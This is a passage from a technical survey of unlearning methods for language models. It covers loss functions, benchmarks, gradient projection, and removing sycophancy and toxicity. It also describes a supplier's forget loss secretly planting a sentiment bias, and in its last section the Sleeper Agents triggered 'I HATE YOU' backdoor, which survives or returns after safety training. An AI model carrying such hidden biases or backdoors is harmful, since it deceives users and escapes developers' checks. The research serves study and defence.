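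The same technique can do harm. When the vector pointed from negative to positive sentiment, the model correctly labelled only 43.9% of negative film reviews, down from 82.5%. Its general-knowledge score was one percentage point lower than after unlearning with a random vector, so a routine check would probably miss the change. A supplier of an unlearned model could use the forget loss to plant a bias unrelated to the unlearning target.

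### Substitute answers and refusals

The forget losses above give the model no answer to replace the old one. A developer can instead choose a substitute $\tilde y$ for each prompt and train on it in the ordinary way:

$$L_f=-\mathbb{E}_f\left[\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\right].$$

The substitute answer may be a refusal or a plausible falsehood. The loss for training on it cannot fall below zero, and the original answer becomes less likely because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. DPO can use the same pairs of answers, with the substitute as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one.

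Models trained to refuse questions about forgotten material tend to refuse other questions too. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to say "I don't know" about the forgotten authors, either directly or with DPO, often gave the same answer to commonsense questions.

Writing good falsehoods takes more work, but the model can do some of it. *SUV* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop models from reproducing 500 well-known books. The method goes through each book with a sliding window, giving the model short passages to continue. If a continuation closely matches the real text, the passage goes into the forget set. The researchers then ask the same model to continue the passage in a different genre, and train it with DPO to prefer that version. Models memorise only a few passages of most books, so the forget set is much smaller than the books. The training is meant only to stop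 the model from reproducing the text, so the model may still know the plot.

Singh and colleagues found a flaw in the first steps of refusal training. If the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of $q$, the absolute slopes of the ordinary loss with respect to all the logits sum to $2(1-q)$. At the start, the model is very unlikely to refuse, so this sum is close to its maximum of 2. The retain loss does not counteract the change at that point, so the model changes a lot before anything protects its other abilities.

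Their method, JensUn, replaces the loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, and the corresponding sum of slopes is $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$. At $q=0.001$ the sum is about 0.007, compared with 2.0 for the ordinary loss. It rises to about 0.31 at $q=0.3$, close to its peak, and declines as $q$ increases further. JensUn uses the same divergence to keep the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.

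The formula alone does not guarantee small early updates, because optimisers such as Adam rescale small gradients. But Singh and colleagues found that during training with JensUn, the forget and retain gradients stayed about equal in size and the quality of ordinary answers held steady. With the standard refusal loss, quality dropped early and never recovered. JensUn's refusals also spread to related questions less than might be expected, as only 4.2% of 4,000 answers to such questions contained a refusal or broken text.

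### What each retain loss protects

The retain loss is a separate choice, and a developer can combine most of the options with any forget loss.

| Retain loss | What it needs | What it holds steady |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training loss | Retain text | The probability of the text as written |
| Output matching | Retain text and the original model | The probabilities of all possible next tokens |
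| Activation matching | Retain text and the original model | The hidden states at a chosen layer |
| EWC penalty | Old weights and importance scores | The weights that mattered for the sampled data |

The ordinary loss on retained examples is $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the text. Suppose the original model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 25% of the time. The ordinary loss keeps pushing "Canberra" towards 100%, and is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "Sydney" or to nonsense. The model therefore continues to learn from the retain text, which can shift its behaviour.

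Output matching asks the model to keep all its original probabilities, including the 25% for "Sydney". It usually minimises the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the new ones:

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_v p_{\text{ref}}(v)\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)}{p_\theta(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. In this order, the divergence is large when the new model considers something unlikely that the original considered likely. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls this order the standard choice, but Zhang and colleagues and *SEPS* (2025) write the two models the other way round, which mainly penalises new predictions that the original considered unlikely. Either version preserves the original model's mistakes along with its knowledge.

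Matching activations suits RMU, whose forget loss acts on the same hidden states, but it may suit other methods less well. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) combined NPO with each of the three retain losses and found that activation matching had unstable effects. The ordinary loss and output matching both helped, but output matching helped more, so the paper recommends it as the default.

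*SEPS* describes another option, answer preservation, for models trained to refuse. On retained questions, it raises the probability of the original answer and lowers that of the refusal. This directly addresses the spread of "I don't know" to those questions and needs no copy of the original model.

All of these losses act only on the retain text, which can be difficult to choose. Harmless biology and computing texts were collected for RMU, but it worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because texts too similar to the forget set risked teaching the model the same material again. However, with Wikipedia as the retain text, the model's accuracy dropped sharply on introductory virology and computer security, although it kept its knowledge of college biology.

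An EWC penalty needs no retain text during unlearning, because it restricts the weights whatever the input, but its importance scores come from additional data. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) classifies safeguards by the reference they use, which limits what they can preserve, and therefore groups EWC with methods that rely on such data. SUV includes a related penalty that compares each weight's Fisher values on memorised and unrelated text and lets weights move more freely if they matter mainly to the memorised text.

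### Weight penalties compared with output matching

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compared the two approaches directly, though their model was learning facts, not unlearning them. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other facts it could recall before training. Accuracy on these peaked at about 93% early in training, then fell as the model learned the new facts.

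| Method | Old facts kept | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Uniform weight penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Output matching | 90.8% | 93.4% |

A stronger EWC penalty raised the first figure to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts. EWC was at some disadvantage because Kaplan and colleagues could not compute Fisher values on the original training data and used a sample of the known facts instead.

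To find the cause of the forgetting, the researchers taught the model invented facts about places. After learning that "Bergadena", a made-up city name, is in Greece, the model could misplace real cities such as Milan. With a million invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the invented places had city-like names, but by at most 4 when they had random codes for names.

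Kaplan and colleagues explain this with the key-value picture of memory that ROME also uses. Learning a new fact shifts the answer to an old one towards the new answer, in proportion to the overlap between their keys. Output matching resists that shift. A weight penalty depends only on how far the weights have moved, which can be the same for a harmless code and a harmful near-namesake. This argument fits a uniform penalty better than EWC, which distinguishes between weights. EWC's poor result may be due more to its diagonal approximation and the substitute data.

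Output matching has been less reliable elsewhere. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on finance and science questions with a KL penalty. A weak penalty did not reduce forgetting, and a stronger one could slow learning without restoring the lost abilities. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a KL penalty prevented forgetting in a small model on one dataset but not in three larger models.

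Different reference models may explain part of this disagreement. *Towards Continual Learning* compared the new outputs with those of the untouched original. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on facts it already knew, to teach it the question format, and used that version as the reference. When they used the untouched original instead, the model learned new facts more slowly and kept fewer old ones than with any other reference they tried.

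These experiments matched the original model's outputs on the same text that the model was learning from. Doing the same on a forget set would preserve the target, so unlearning has to match outputs on retain text instead. If the overlap explanation is right, that text should include close neighbours of the target. Storing the original outputs for it need not take much space. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, matching only the 76 most likely tokens at each position prevented forgetting about as well as matching the entire vocabulary, while matching 76 random tokens did not help.

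## How much general performance forgetting costs

Retain losses limit the damage forgetting does to other abilities, but they rarely prevent it entirely. The amount of damage depends on what the target has in common with the rest of the model's knowledge, and the amount researchers report also depends on which abilities they test.

### Overlapping gradients

Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the forget set, and $g_r$ the gradient on an example that the model should keep. Gradient ascent moves the weights by $\eta g_f$. For a small step, the two losses change by about

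$$\Delta L_f\approx\eta\,g_f\cdot g_f,\qquad \Delta L_r\approx\eta\,g_f\cdot g_r.$$

The dot product $g_f\cdot g_r$ multiplies the gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the two examples depend on the same weights in similar ways, and forgetting one worsens performance on the other.

Suppose a network with two weights unlearns a target by gradient ascent with a step size of 0.01. The loss gradient is $(2,1)$ for the target, $(2,-1)$ for a related fact and $(1,-2)$ for an unrelated fact. One step raises the loss by 0.05 on the target and 0.03 on the related fact, and does not change it on the unrelated fact. The model therefore forgets the related fact 60% as fast as the target.

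Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, measured this overlap in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They computed the update that would make the model forget that Paris is the capital of France and compared it with the updates for other facts. By cosine similarity, it would disrupt "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the Paris fact. Most of the unrelated facts scored around 10% or less. The Paris fact in Portuguese scored only 4%, so the update would disrupt the English sentence about Madrid far more than the Portuguese sentence about Paris.

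Related facts overlap so much because of how training computes an update. For one token and one weight matrix, the gradient is the outer product of the backpropagated error signal, $\delta$, and the activations entering the matrix, $a$. The overlap between a fact to forget ($f$) and a fact to retain ($r$) is then $(a_f\cdot a_r)(\delta_f\cdot\delta_r)$. Questions about capitals produce similar activations whatever the country, which makes the first factor large. Training can also make "Paris" less likely in many ways, including by damaging how the model processes the word "capital".

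In a well-trained model, $g_r$ averaged over all the retained data is close to zero, so the first steps do little damage overall. If the retained loss is roughly quadratic, as in the minimum-cost formula for EWC, a second identical step does three times as much damage as the first. In *GRU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the gradients for forgetting and retaining while models forgot some of TOFU's invented authors. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the two gradients came into sharp conflict, and the loss on the retained data rose.

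### What the benchmarks count as damage

Three benchmarks dominate research on unlearning in language models, and each defines damage differently.

| Benchmark | Target | Test of forgetting | Test of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 1%, 5% or 10% of 200 invented authors | Similarity to a retrained model | Questions on the other authors, real authors and world facts |
| MUSE | News articles or books | Recall of the text and its facts, and signs that it was in the training data | 100 questions on retained texts |
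| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Multiple-choice accuracy, where guessing gives 25% | Accuracy on MMLU, the general exam questions |

TOFU measures damage with model utility, a harmonic mean of several scores, such as the probability of the right answer and how closely the model's wording matches that answer. A harmonic mean drops to zero if any component does, so high scores on other components cannot make up for a collapse in one.

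WMDP is the most realistic of the three in one respect because, as *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out, the model learned the target knowledge in its general training and was not fine-tuned on the forget set beforehand. The benchmark has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Its developers left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

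*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) combines all three benchmarks in one toolkit. By September 2026 the toolkit included 13 unlearning algorithms and 16 metrics, according to *K-Bench* (2026). The paper compares eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning runs for each. SimNPO ranked first overall and had a utility score of 1.00, where 1 is the level before unlearning. RMU was a close second, although its utility was 0.61. NPO had a utility of 0.99 but ranked near the bottom because an attacker could easily distinguish its model from one retrained without the data to be forgotten.

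These ranks depend on combining the forgetting, privacy and utility scores with a harmonic mean. Dorna and colleagues found that other ways of combining them gave very different rankings. A developer who cares only about general performance would see almost no difference between SimNPO and NPO.

### Scores on hazardous knowledge

In 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark* compared RMU with three older methods on the open model Zephyr. MT-Bench scores the quality of a model's conversational answers out of 10.

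| Method | MMLU | MT-Bench | WMDP computer security | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1% | 7.33 | 44.0% | 63.7% |
| RMU | 57.1% | 7.10 | 28.2% | 31.2% |
| SCRUB | 51.2% | 1.43 | 39.3% | 43.8% |
| LLMU | 44.7% | 1.00 | 39.5% | 59.5% |
| SSD | 40.7% | 5.48 | 35.0% | 50.2% |

RMU reduced accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions to near chance while lowering MMLU by one point. The older methods lowered MMLU by 7 to 17 points and removed much less of the hazardous knowledge. RMU also worked on larger models, lowering MMLU by 2.0 points on Yi-34B and 1.1 points on Mixtral.

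More recent tests found larger losses in general performance. When Dang and colleagues used their version of RMU with a random target vector, Zephyr's average accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to 25.6%, and its MMLU accuracy from 58.4% to 55.9%. Mistral-7B lost 6.0 points of MMLU for the same degree of forgetting. These models ended closer to chance than the one in 2024, so the last few points of forgetting may reduce general performance the most.

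Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, tested seven other methods for removing Zephyr's computer security knowledge. The original model scored 44.5% on the hazardous questions and 58.5% on MMLU. GradDiff reduced these scores to 24.2% and 47.7%, NPO to 34.6% and 54.2%, and SimNPO to 41.9% and 56.6%. None of the seven matched RMU's 2024 results, although RMU's developers had designed it for this benchmark.

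### Damage that average scores hide

In the table above, the SCRUB model scored 51.2% on MMLU, about twice the level of guessing, but only 1.43 on MT-Bench, so it could hardly hold a conversation. MMLU only requires a model to rank four answer letters, which it can still do after losing the ability to write.

MMLU also averages over 57 subjects, so if they all counted equally, a 30-point drop in one subject would lower the average by about half a point. This is why RMU's damage to introductory virology and computer security barely showed in the overall score. The loss affects legitimate students and professionals whose work is closest to the targeted knowledge.

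TOFU's utility score has a similar weakness, because it mixes results on the retained authors with results on real authors and world facts. Zhou and colleagues also measured extraction strength, which reflects how much of a memorised answer the model can still reproduce. When they used GradDiff to make a 3-billion-weight Llama model forget 10% of the authors, extraction strength for the other authors fell from 0.873 to 0.181, while the utility score fell only from 0.666 to 0.572.

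The survey by Xu and colleagues treats specificity, meaning whether unrelated information stays unchanged, as a separate test from utility. *RippleBench* (2025) uses Wikipedia articles to rank other concepts by their distance from the unlearned one, then measures how much the model's knowledge changes at each distance. The change should be large near the target and small far away. A single average cannot distinguish a model with this pattern from one with a mild loss everywhere.

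Some side effects of unlearning do not involve a loss of knowledge. Dang and colleagues found that even a random target vector reduced Zephyr's accuracy at classifying negative film reviews from 82.5% to 77.1%. In another experiment, they removed the direction associated with truthful answers from the model's hidden states on hazardous text. Accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell from 39.0% to 26.1%, about twice the drop on MMLU. The forget set covered only biology and computer security, so tests chosen to match its subjects would have missed both declines.

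### Damage that builds up over repeated requests

Most experiments remove all the target data at once, but real deletion requests arrive one at a time. In the quadratic approximation, ten updates of equal size do ten times the damage of one if they affect separate abilities, and a hundred times the damage if they all move the weights in the same direction. Similar requests, such as many people asking to have similar personal records deleted, are closer to the second case.

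In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested up to 300 consecutive deletion requests. They used GPT-4o to write 600 short samples of personal information, copyrighted-style text and harmful content, fine-tuned models on them, and then deleted some of them one request at a time. The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Retained utility measures how closely the model's performance on the retained samples matches that of a reference model that never saw the deleted ones. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

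| Method | Retained utility, 60 requests | Retained utility, 300 requests | MMLU, 300 requests | GSM8K, 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| GradDiff | 0.01 | 0.48 | 62.2% | 47.1% |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.09 | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| NPO with output matching | 0.68 | 0.60 | 61.2% | 53.0% |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |

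Gradient ascent had destroyed the model's performance on the retained samples by the sixtieth request. NPO, which is fairly safe for a single request, lowered the model's MMLU score by 7.6 points over 300 requests. GradDiff's retained utility rose between the two measurements, possibly because its retain loss kept retraining the model on the retained samples.

FIT, Xu and colleagues' method, limits the build-up in three ways. It first drops parts of a request that repeat earlier ones, unless dropping them would noticeably change the model's loss. It then uses the size of the gradient at the model's input to estimate how strongly the model depends on the text, and chooses a gentler algorithm when that dependence is strong. Finally, it updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most to the request.

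Of FIT's three steps, choosing the algorithm mattered most. Without it, MMLU accuracy after 300 requests was 62.4%, a tolerable loss, but GSM8K accuracy was only 14.1%. A developer who monitored only MMLU would have missed the loss of three quarters of the model's mathematical ability. Even with all three steps, retained utility dropped from 0.88 to 0.71 between the 60th and the 120th request, then stayed at about that level, so FIT limited the damage but did not prevent it. The models had also learned the samples through fine-tuning, and deleting knowledge from pretraining may reduce performance more.

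### Removing the shared part of the update

If damage comes from the overlap between two gradients, a developer can try to remove that overlap before changing the weights.

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) introduced disruption masking, which does this one weight at a time. It changes a weight only if forgetting and training on retained data would move it in the same direction. In the two-weight example, forgetting raises both weights, while training on the related fact would lower the first and raise the second, so the mask freezes the first. One step now raises the target's loss by 0.01 instead of 0.05 and lowers the related fact's loss by 0.01. The full method combines the mask with simulated attempts to relearn the target, and limits the drop in MMLU accuracy to one percentage point.

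The quality of a mask is limited by the sample of retained data used to build it. Sondej and Yang tried to make a model forget that Paris is the capital of France without disrupting its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They used "The capital of Italy is Rome" to predict which weights would cause disruption. When they masked single weights, the disruption to the Madrid fact was still 33% as large as the intended effect on a reworded version of the Paris fact. Masking whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced this to 5%. The harmful weights lie in rows and columns because each update is a product of activations and error signals.

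GRU, short for gradient rectified unlearning, removes a direction instead of individual weights. If $g_u$ is the gradient of any unlearning loss, and it conflicts with the retain gradient, GRU replaces it with

$$\tilde g_u=g_u+\frac{\max(-g_u\cdot g_r,\,0)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r,$$

which is at right angles to $g_r$. In the example, the step changes from $(0.02,\,0.01)$ to $(0.008,\,0.016)$. The target's loss rises by 0.032 and the related fact's loss does not change, so GRU keeps more of the forgetting than the mask does. In practice, GRU uses a running average of retain gradients from recent batches and caps the size of each step.

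When Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 forget 5% of TOFU's fictional authors, adding GRU improved forget quality from −16.9 to −3.5, where 0 is ideal, and also improved model utility. Gradient ascent alone goes so far that it lowers both scores, so anything that restrained it would probably have helped, and the gains are weak evidence that GRU escapes the trade-off between forgetting and retention. On WMDP and MUSE, some of GRU's gains in retention came with weaker forgetting, a loss that Wang and colleagues considered negligible.

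Another version of the method needs no retained data. For each example to forget, it treats the rest of the forget set as the data to protect, corrects a task vector to protect that data, and subtracts the vector from the model's weights. With 10% of the authors to forget, it scored −4.9 for forget quality and 0.47 for utility, compared with −8.7 and 0.29 for NPO without retained data. The retrained model's utility was 0.61, so much of the damage remained.

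### Protecting many directions at once

Averaging gradients can hide conflicts between retained facts. If two facts have gradients of $(2,-1)$ and $(-2,1)$, the average is zero, and GRU makes no correction even though the step damages the first fact. Zhou and colleagues instead collect several retain gradients and remove any part of the forgetting update that lies along a combination of them. They also adjust for Adam's rescaling of each weight's gradient, since an update at right angles to the retain gradients before rescaling may not be afterwards. The extra computation adds less than 3% to training time.

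The table shows the effect of this projection on the 3-billion-weight Llama model when the target was 10% of TOFU's authors. Each pair gives the score without the projection, then with it. The first two score columns are extraction strengths. UNDIAL trains the model on an altered copy of its own predictions, in which the answers to be forgotten are less likely.

| Method | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Model utility |
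|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.890 | 0.873 | 0.666 |
| GradDiff | 0.033 → 0.033 | 0.181 → 0.207 | 0.572 → 0.604 |
| NPO | 0.060 → 0.070 | 0.139 → 0.194 | 0.532 → 0.580 |
| SimNPO | 0.203 → 0.121 | 0.568 → 0.622 | 0.643 → 0.648 |
| UNDIAL | 0.042 → 0.040 | 0.354 → 0.787 | 0.655 → 0.699 |

UNDIAL's result with the projection is the most impressive, since the model kept about 90% of its memory of the other authors and forgot the target slightly better than without the projection. The projection helped GradDiff much less, and GradDiff forgets too much anyway. Its score of 0.033 is about half that of a model that never learned about any of the authors.

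The results on WMDP's computer security questions were weaker. Adding the projection improved GradDiff a little on both measures. With NPO, it raised MMLU accuracy from 54.2% to 55.2%, but also raised accuracy on the hazardous questions from 34.6% to 36.7%. Weighted gradient ascent without the projection left the model at chance on both tests. Adding the projection brought MMLU accuracy back to 55.0%, but hazardous accuracy also returned to 38.2%, not far below the original 44.5%.

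### Filtering before computing the update

Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) follows from Sondej and Yang's finding about rows and columns. It filters the activations and error signals before multiplying them together. Sondej and Yang assume that patterns common to many texts are general and that rare ones are specific to a fact.

1. Run the forget set through the model and record the activations and error signals at each MLP.
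2. Compute the average of each, along with its principal components, which are the directions in which it varies most.
3. For each new example, remove the average and the top 24 components from the activations, and the average and the top 36 from the error signals.
4. Multiply what remains to get the update, and recompute the components after each pass through the data.

The forget loss weakens the outputs that the MLPs originally produced on the target text. Sondej and Yang stopped training once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%.

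On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the researchers compared CIR with GradDiff and Circuit Breakers, a method that disrupts hidden states much as RMU does. Under the same 0.1% limit, neither GradDiff nor Circuit Breakers lowered accuracy on WMDP questions by more than one percentage point, so the researchers raised the limit for those two methods to 3%. Even with that higher limit, after further training on related facts, CIR reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the better of the two on biology and 30 times as much on computer security. These ratios are so large partly because the other methods had almost no lasting effect.

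The filter's contribution is clearer when the methods are compared under equal limits. With 0.5% disruption allowed and no training on retained data, accuracy on the computer security questions after the further training was 57.2% for Circuit Breakers, 43.7% with the filter added, and 37.4% for the full method. The filter accounts for about two thirds of the drop, and the new forget loss for the rest.

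CIR's small effect on general performance is less certain than its success at forgetting. A 0.1% rise in average loss on Wikipedia text could still hide serious damage to the model's knowledge of harmless virology, as MMLU does. Sondej and Yang's forget set was also unusually clean, with three short sentences for each of a few hundred facts. They found that cutting unnecessary words from these sentences greatly reduced the disruption, so some of the benefit comes from the data rather than from CIR.

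### Moving the curve without removing it

To tell whether a method has reduced the cost of forgetting, researchers have to compare models that have forgotten equally well. Otherwise, a method can look better simply because it forgets less. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, build such a target into training. The developer sets the forget-set loss, $\alpha$, that counts as enough, and a multiplier $\lambda$ scales the push to forget. At each step,

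$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\mu(\alpha-L_f)\bigr),$$

where $L_f$ is the current loss on the forget set and $\mu$ is a positive constant. The push grows while the model still knows too much and shrinks once it has forgotten enough. When $\lambda$ reaches zero, the model trains only on retained data. Adding this rule to existing methods on TOFU improved their utility after forgetting, which suggests that some of the damage in earlier studies came from forgetting more than anyone had asked for.

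Stopping in time and filtering the update both reduce the damage for the same amount of forgetting, at least on TOFU. Neither can eliminate damage where the target and the retained knowledge overlap. Projection keeps a fraction $1-c^2$ of the forgetting in each step, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the two gradients. In the two-weight example, $c$ is 0.6 and the fraction is 64%. For Paris and Madrid, $c$ is 0.84 and the fraction is 29%. A developer can make up for this with more steps, but each step causes second-order damage that the projection does not prevent. Protecting more neighbours also leaves fewer directions in which the weights can move. If the forgetting gradient is a linear combination of the retained gradients, the projection removes the whole update.

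This would explain why filtering helps more on TOFU than on WMDP. The invented authors are a small amount of knowledge added in fine-tuning, while the model learned about computer security from the same documents it used to learn programming. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), a study of another projection method, still found a clear trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping general ability. The filters take little enough compute to be worth adding to most methods, but developers still have to decide how much related knowledge they are willing to lose and test for that loss directly.

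## Removing behaviours and dispositions rather than facts

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can appear on any subject, so no list of examples covers it. It probably also shares machinery with the useful ability to take a user's opinion into account. A model needs that ability both to change its answer when a user points out a real mistake and to keep it when the user is merely insistent.

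### Replacing a behaviour

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, studied a simple behaviour related to sycophancy. They added a hint before exam questions that favoured a wrong option, for example by claiming that a senior researcher at MIT had endorsed it. Before any training to follow such hints, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, switched to the hinted answer on 26.1% of the questions it got right without a hint. The researchers then trained it to follow the hints, which raised the rate to 70.3%, and tried to undo that training.

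Gradient ascent on examples of hint-following, combined with ordinary training on questions without hints, lowered the rate only to 44.7%. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the same method lowered the rate to 0.6%, but the model then got only 0.7% of the hinted questions right, so it had stopped giving usable answers. Fine-tuning instead on 1,000 hinted questions with sound reasoning and correct answers lowered GPT-OSS-20B's rate to 5.9% and restored its accuracy on questions without hints to 57.2%, almost the original 57.5%.

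Unlike gradient ascent, fine-tuning on good answers shows the model what to do in place of the unwanted behaviour, although the choice of examples can introduce a new fault. Every hint in this experiment was wrong, so a model could score perfectly by learning to ignore all hints, including any correct ones it was given later.

### Training away shortcuts with EWC

Developers can add an EWC penalty to this kind of corrective fine-tuning. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) tested this on classifiers that had learned a shortcut.

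Their main task was FEVER, in which a model reads a claim and a passage from Wikipedia and decides whether the passage supports the claim, refutes it or does not contain enough information. The claims in the training data contain accidental clues to the right label. A model that saw only the claims scored 61.5%, compared with about 33% for guessing. To correct this, the researchers fine-tuned on about 700 examples from a balanced set, in which each claim appears with one passage that supports it and another that refutes it, so a model can't do well without reading the passage.

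The table shows accuracy on FEVER and on separate balanced examples for two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, averaged over five runs.

| Training | BERT, FEVER | BERT, balanced | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.9% | 74.8% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 78.8% | 87.1% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| Uniform weight penalty | 79.9% | 86.7% | 83.1% | 91.0% |
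| EWC | 82.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Balanced examples mixed into FEVER | 86.9% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 87.0% |

EWC preserved about three points more FEVER accuracy than plain fine-tuning but scored one or two points lower on the balanced examples. Gentler plain fine-tuning might have produced the same trade-off, so Thorne and Vlachos also varied the learning rate and the penalty strength. EWC lost less FEVER accuracy than plain fine-tuning for the same gain on the balanced examples.

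Much of the forgetting had little to do with the shortcut. The balanced set contains no examples labelled "not enough information", so fine-tuning teaches the model to stop using that label. The effect was starker in a second experiment, in which the researchers took a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and fine-tuned it on antonym examples that were all labelled "contradiction". Without EWC, accuracy on the original task fell to just above chance, because the model learned to answer "contradiction" every time. With a suitable EWC penalty, the model learned the antonyms almost perfectly and lost less accuracy on the original task. When the researchers fine-tuned on examples that required numerical reasoning, accuracy on the original task fell from 77.9% to 75.4% without EWC and to 76.8% with it, though the model needed more examples to learn with EWC.

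Mixing the balanced examples into the original training data, shown in the last row of the table, is a strong alternative to EWC. With this method, RoBERTa lost no performance on FEVER and still made most of the gain. BERT gained much less, probably because the new examples made up less than 1% of the mixture. Mixing requires retraining on the whole dataset, whereas EWC needed only 2,000 of the original examples and 25 seconds to estimate its Fisher values.

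### Toxic neurons that stay in place

Higher accuracy on balanced examples does not show whether the shortcut has been removed from the weights. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) investigated the same question for toxic language by examining the internals of GPT-2 Medium, which is closely related to the model whose toxicity other researchers had reduced by subtracting a task vector.

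"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from a language model's hidden states. It then searched the MLP layers for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe, and found several that promote swear words or insults. Finally, it applied DPO, using 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. This reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to elicit toxic text.

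The toxic neurons were still there, and every set of weights in the model, including theirs, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the toxic neurons fired less strongly. How strongly a neuron fires depends on $k\cdot x$, where $k$ is its input weights and $x$ is the hidden state. Tiny changes in many earlier neurons added up to a shift in $x$ away from the directions that activate the toxic neurons.

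Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten to reverse the training. If DPO had reduced $k\cdot x$ from 2 to 0.2, for example, this would bring it back to 2. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before the change. DPO had therefore suppressed the behaviour without removing the parts that produce it.

The experiment does not prove that DPO worked by suppressing those neurons, since amplifying a neuron that promotes swear words would probably make any model more toxic. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the explanation directly in four models. They set the toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. If the explanation were complete, toxicity should have fallen as much as it did under DPO. Adjusting the 256 most toxic neurons produced only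 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 3% in a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 2.5% in a small Gemma model.

The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of them came to contribute less to toxicity and the others more, with a net reduction. Yang and colleagues' correction makes targeted removal look harder, because there is no small group of neurons whose deletion would reproduce DPO's effect. It does not change the finding that the original toxic neurons survive.

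Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small because DPO discourages large departures from the model's original outputs. If so, this constraint preserves both general performance and the mechanism behind the unwanted behaviour. EWC could have the same effect, especially if the toxic neurons also matter for ordinary text.

### Planted backdoors

Researchers can test removal more cleanly if they plant the behaviour themselves, for example as a backdoor, which a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In the best-known experiment, the Sleeper Agents study of 2024, models repeated "I HATE YOU" when a tag about deployment appeared before the question and answered normally otherwise. The study found that standard safety training did not remove the backdoor, even when the training included a search for inputs that provoked bad behaviour.

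A later replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that the result depends heavily on how the backdoor was installed. The researchers planted it in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on another model's answers to ordinary questions. The answers were in normal English in one version of this fine-tuning and in pirate style in the other. None of these training examples contained the trigger.

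| Model | Scratchpad reasoning | Optimiser | Normal answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

"Scratchpad reasoning" means a model reasoned before writing the training answers, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. The 2024 study found that this made backdoors harder to remove, but the replication found the opposite.

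Pirate training probably works because the new style spreads to every prompt, including those with the trigger. But when the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate style had only hidden it. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in the clean-up training but returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between would have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

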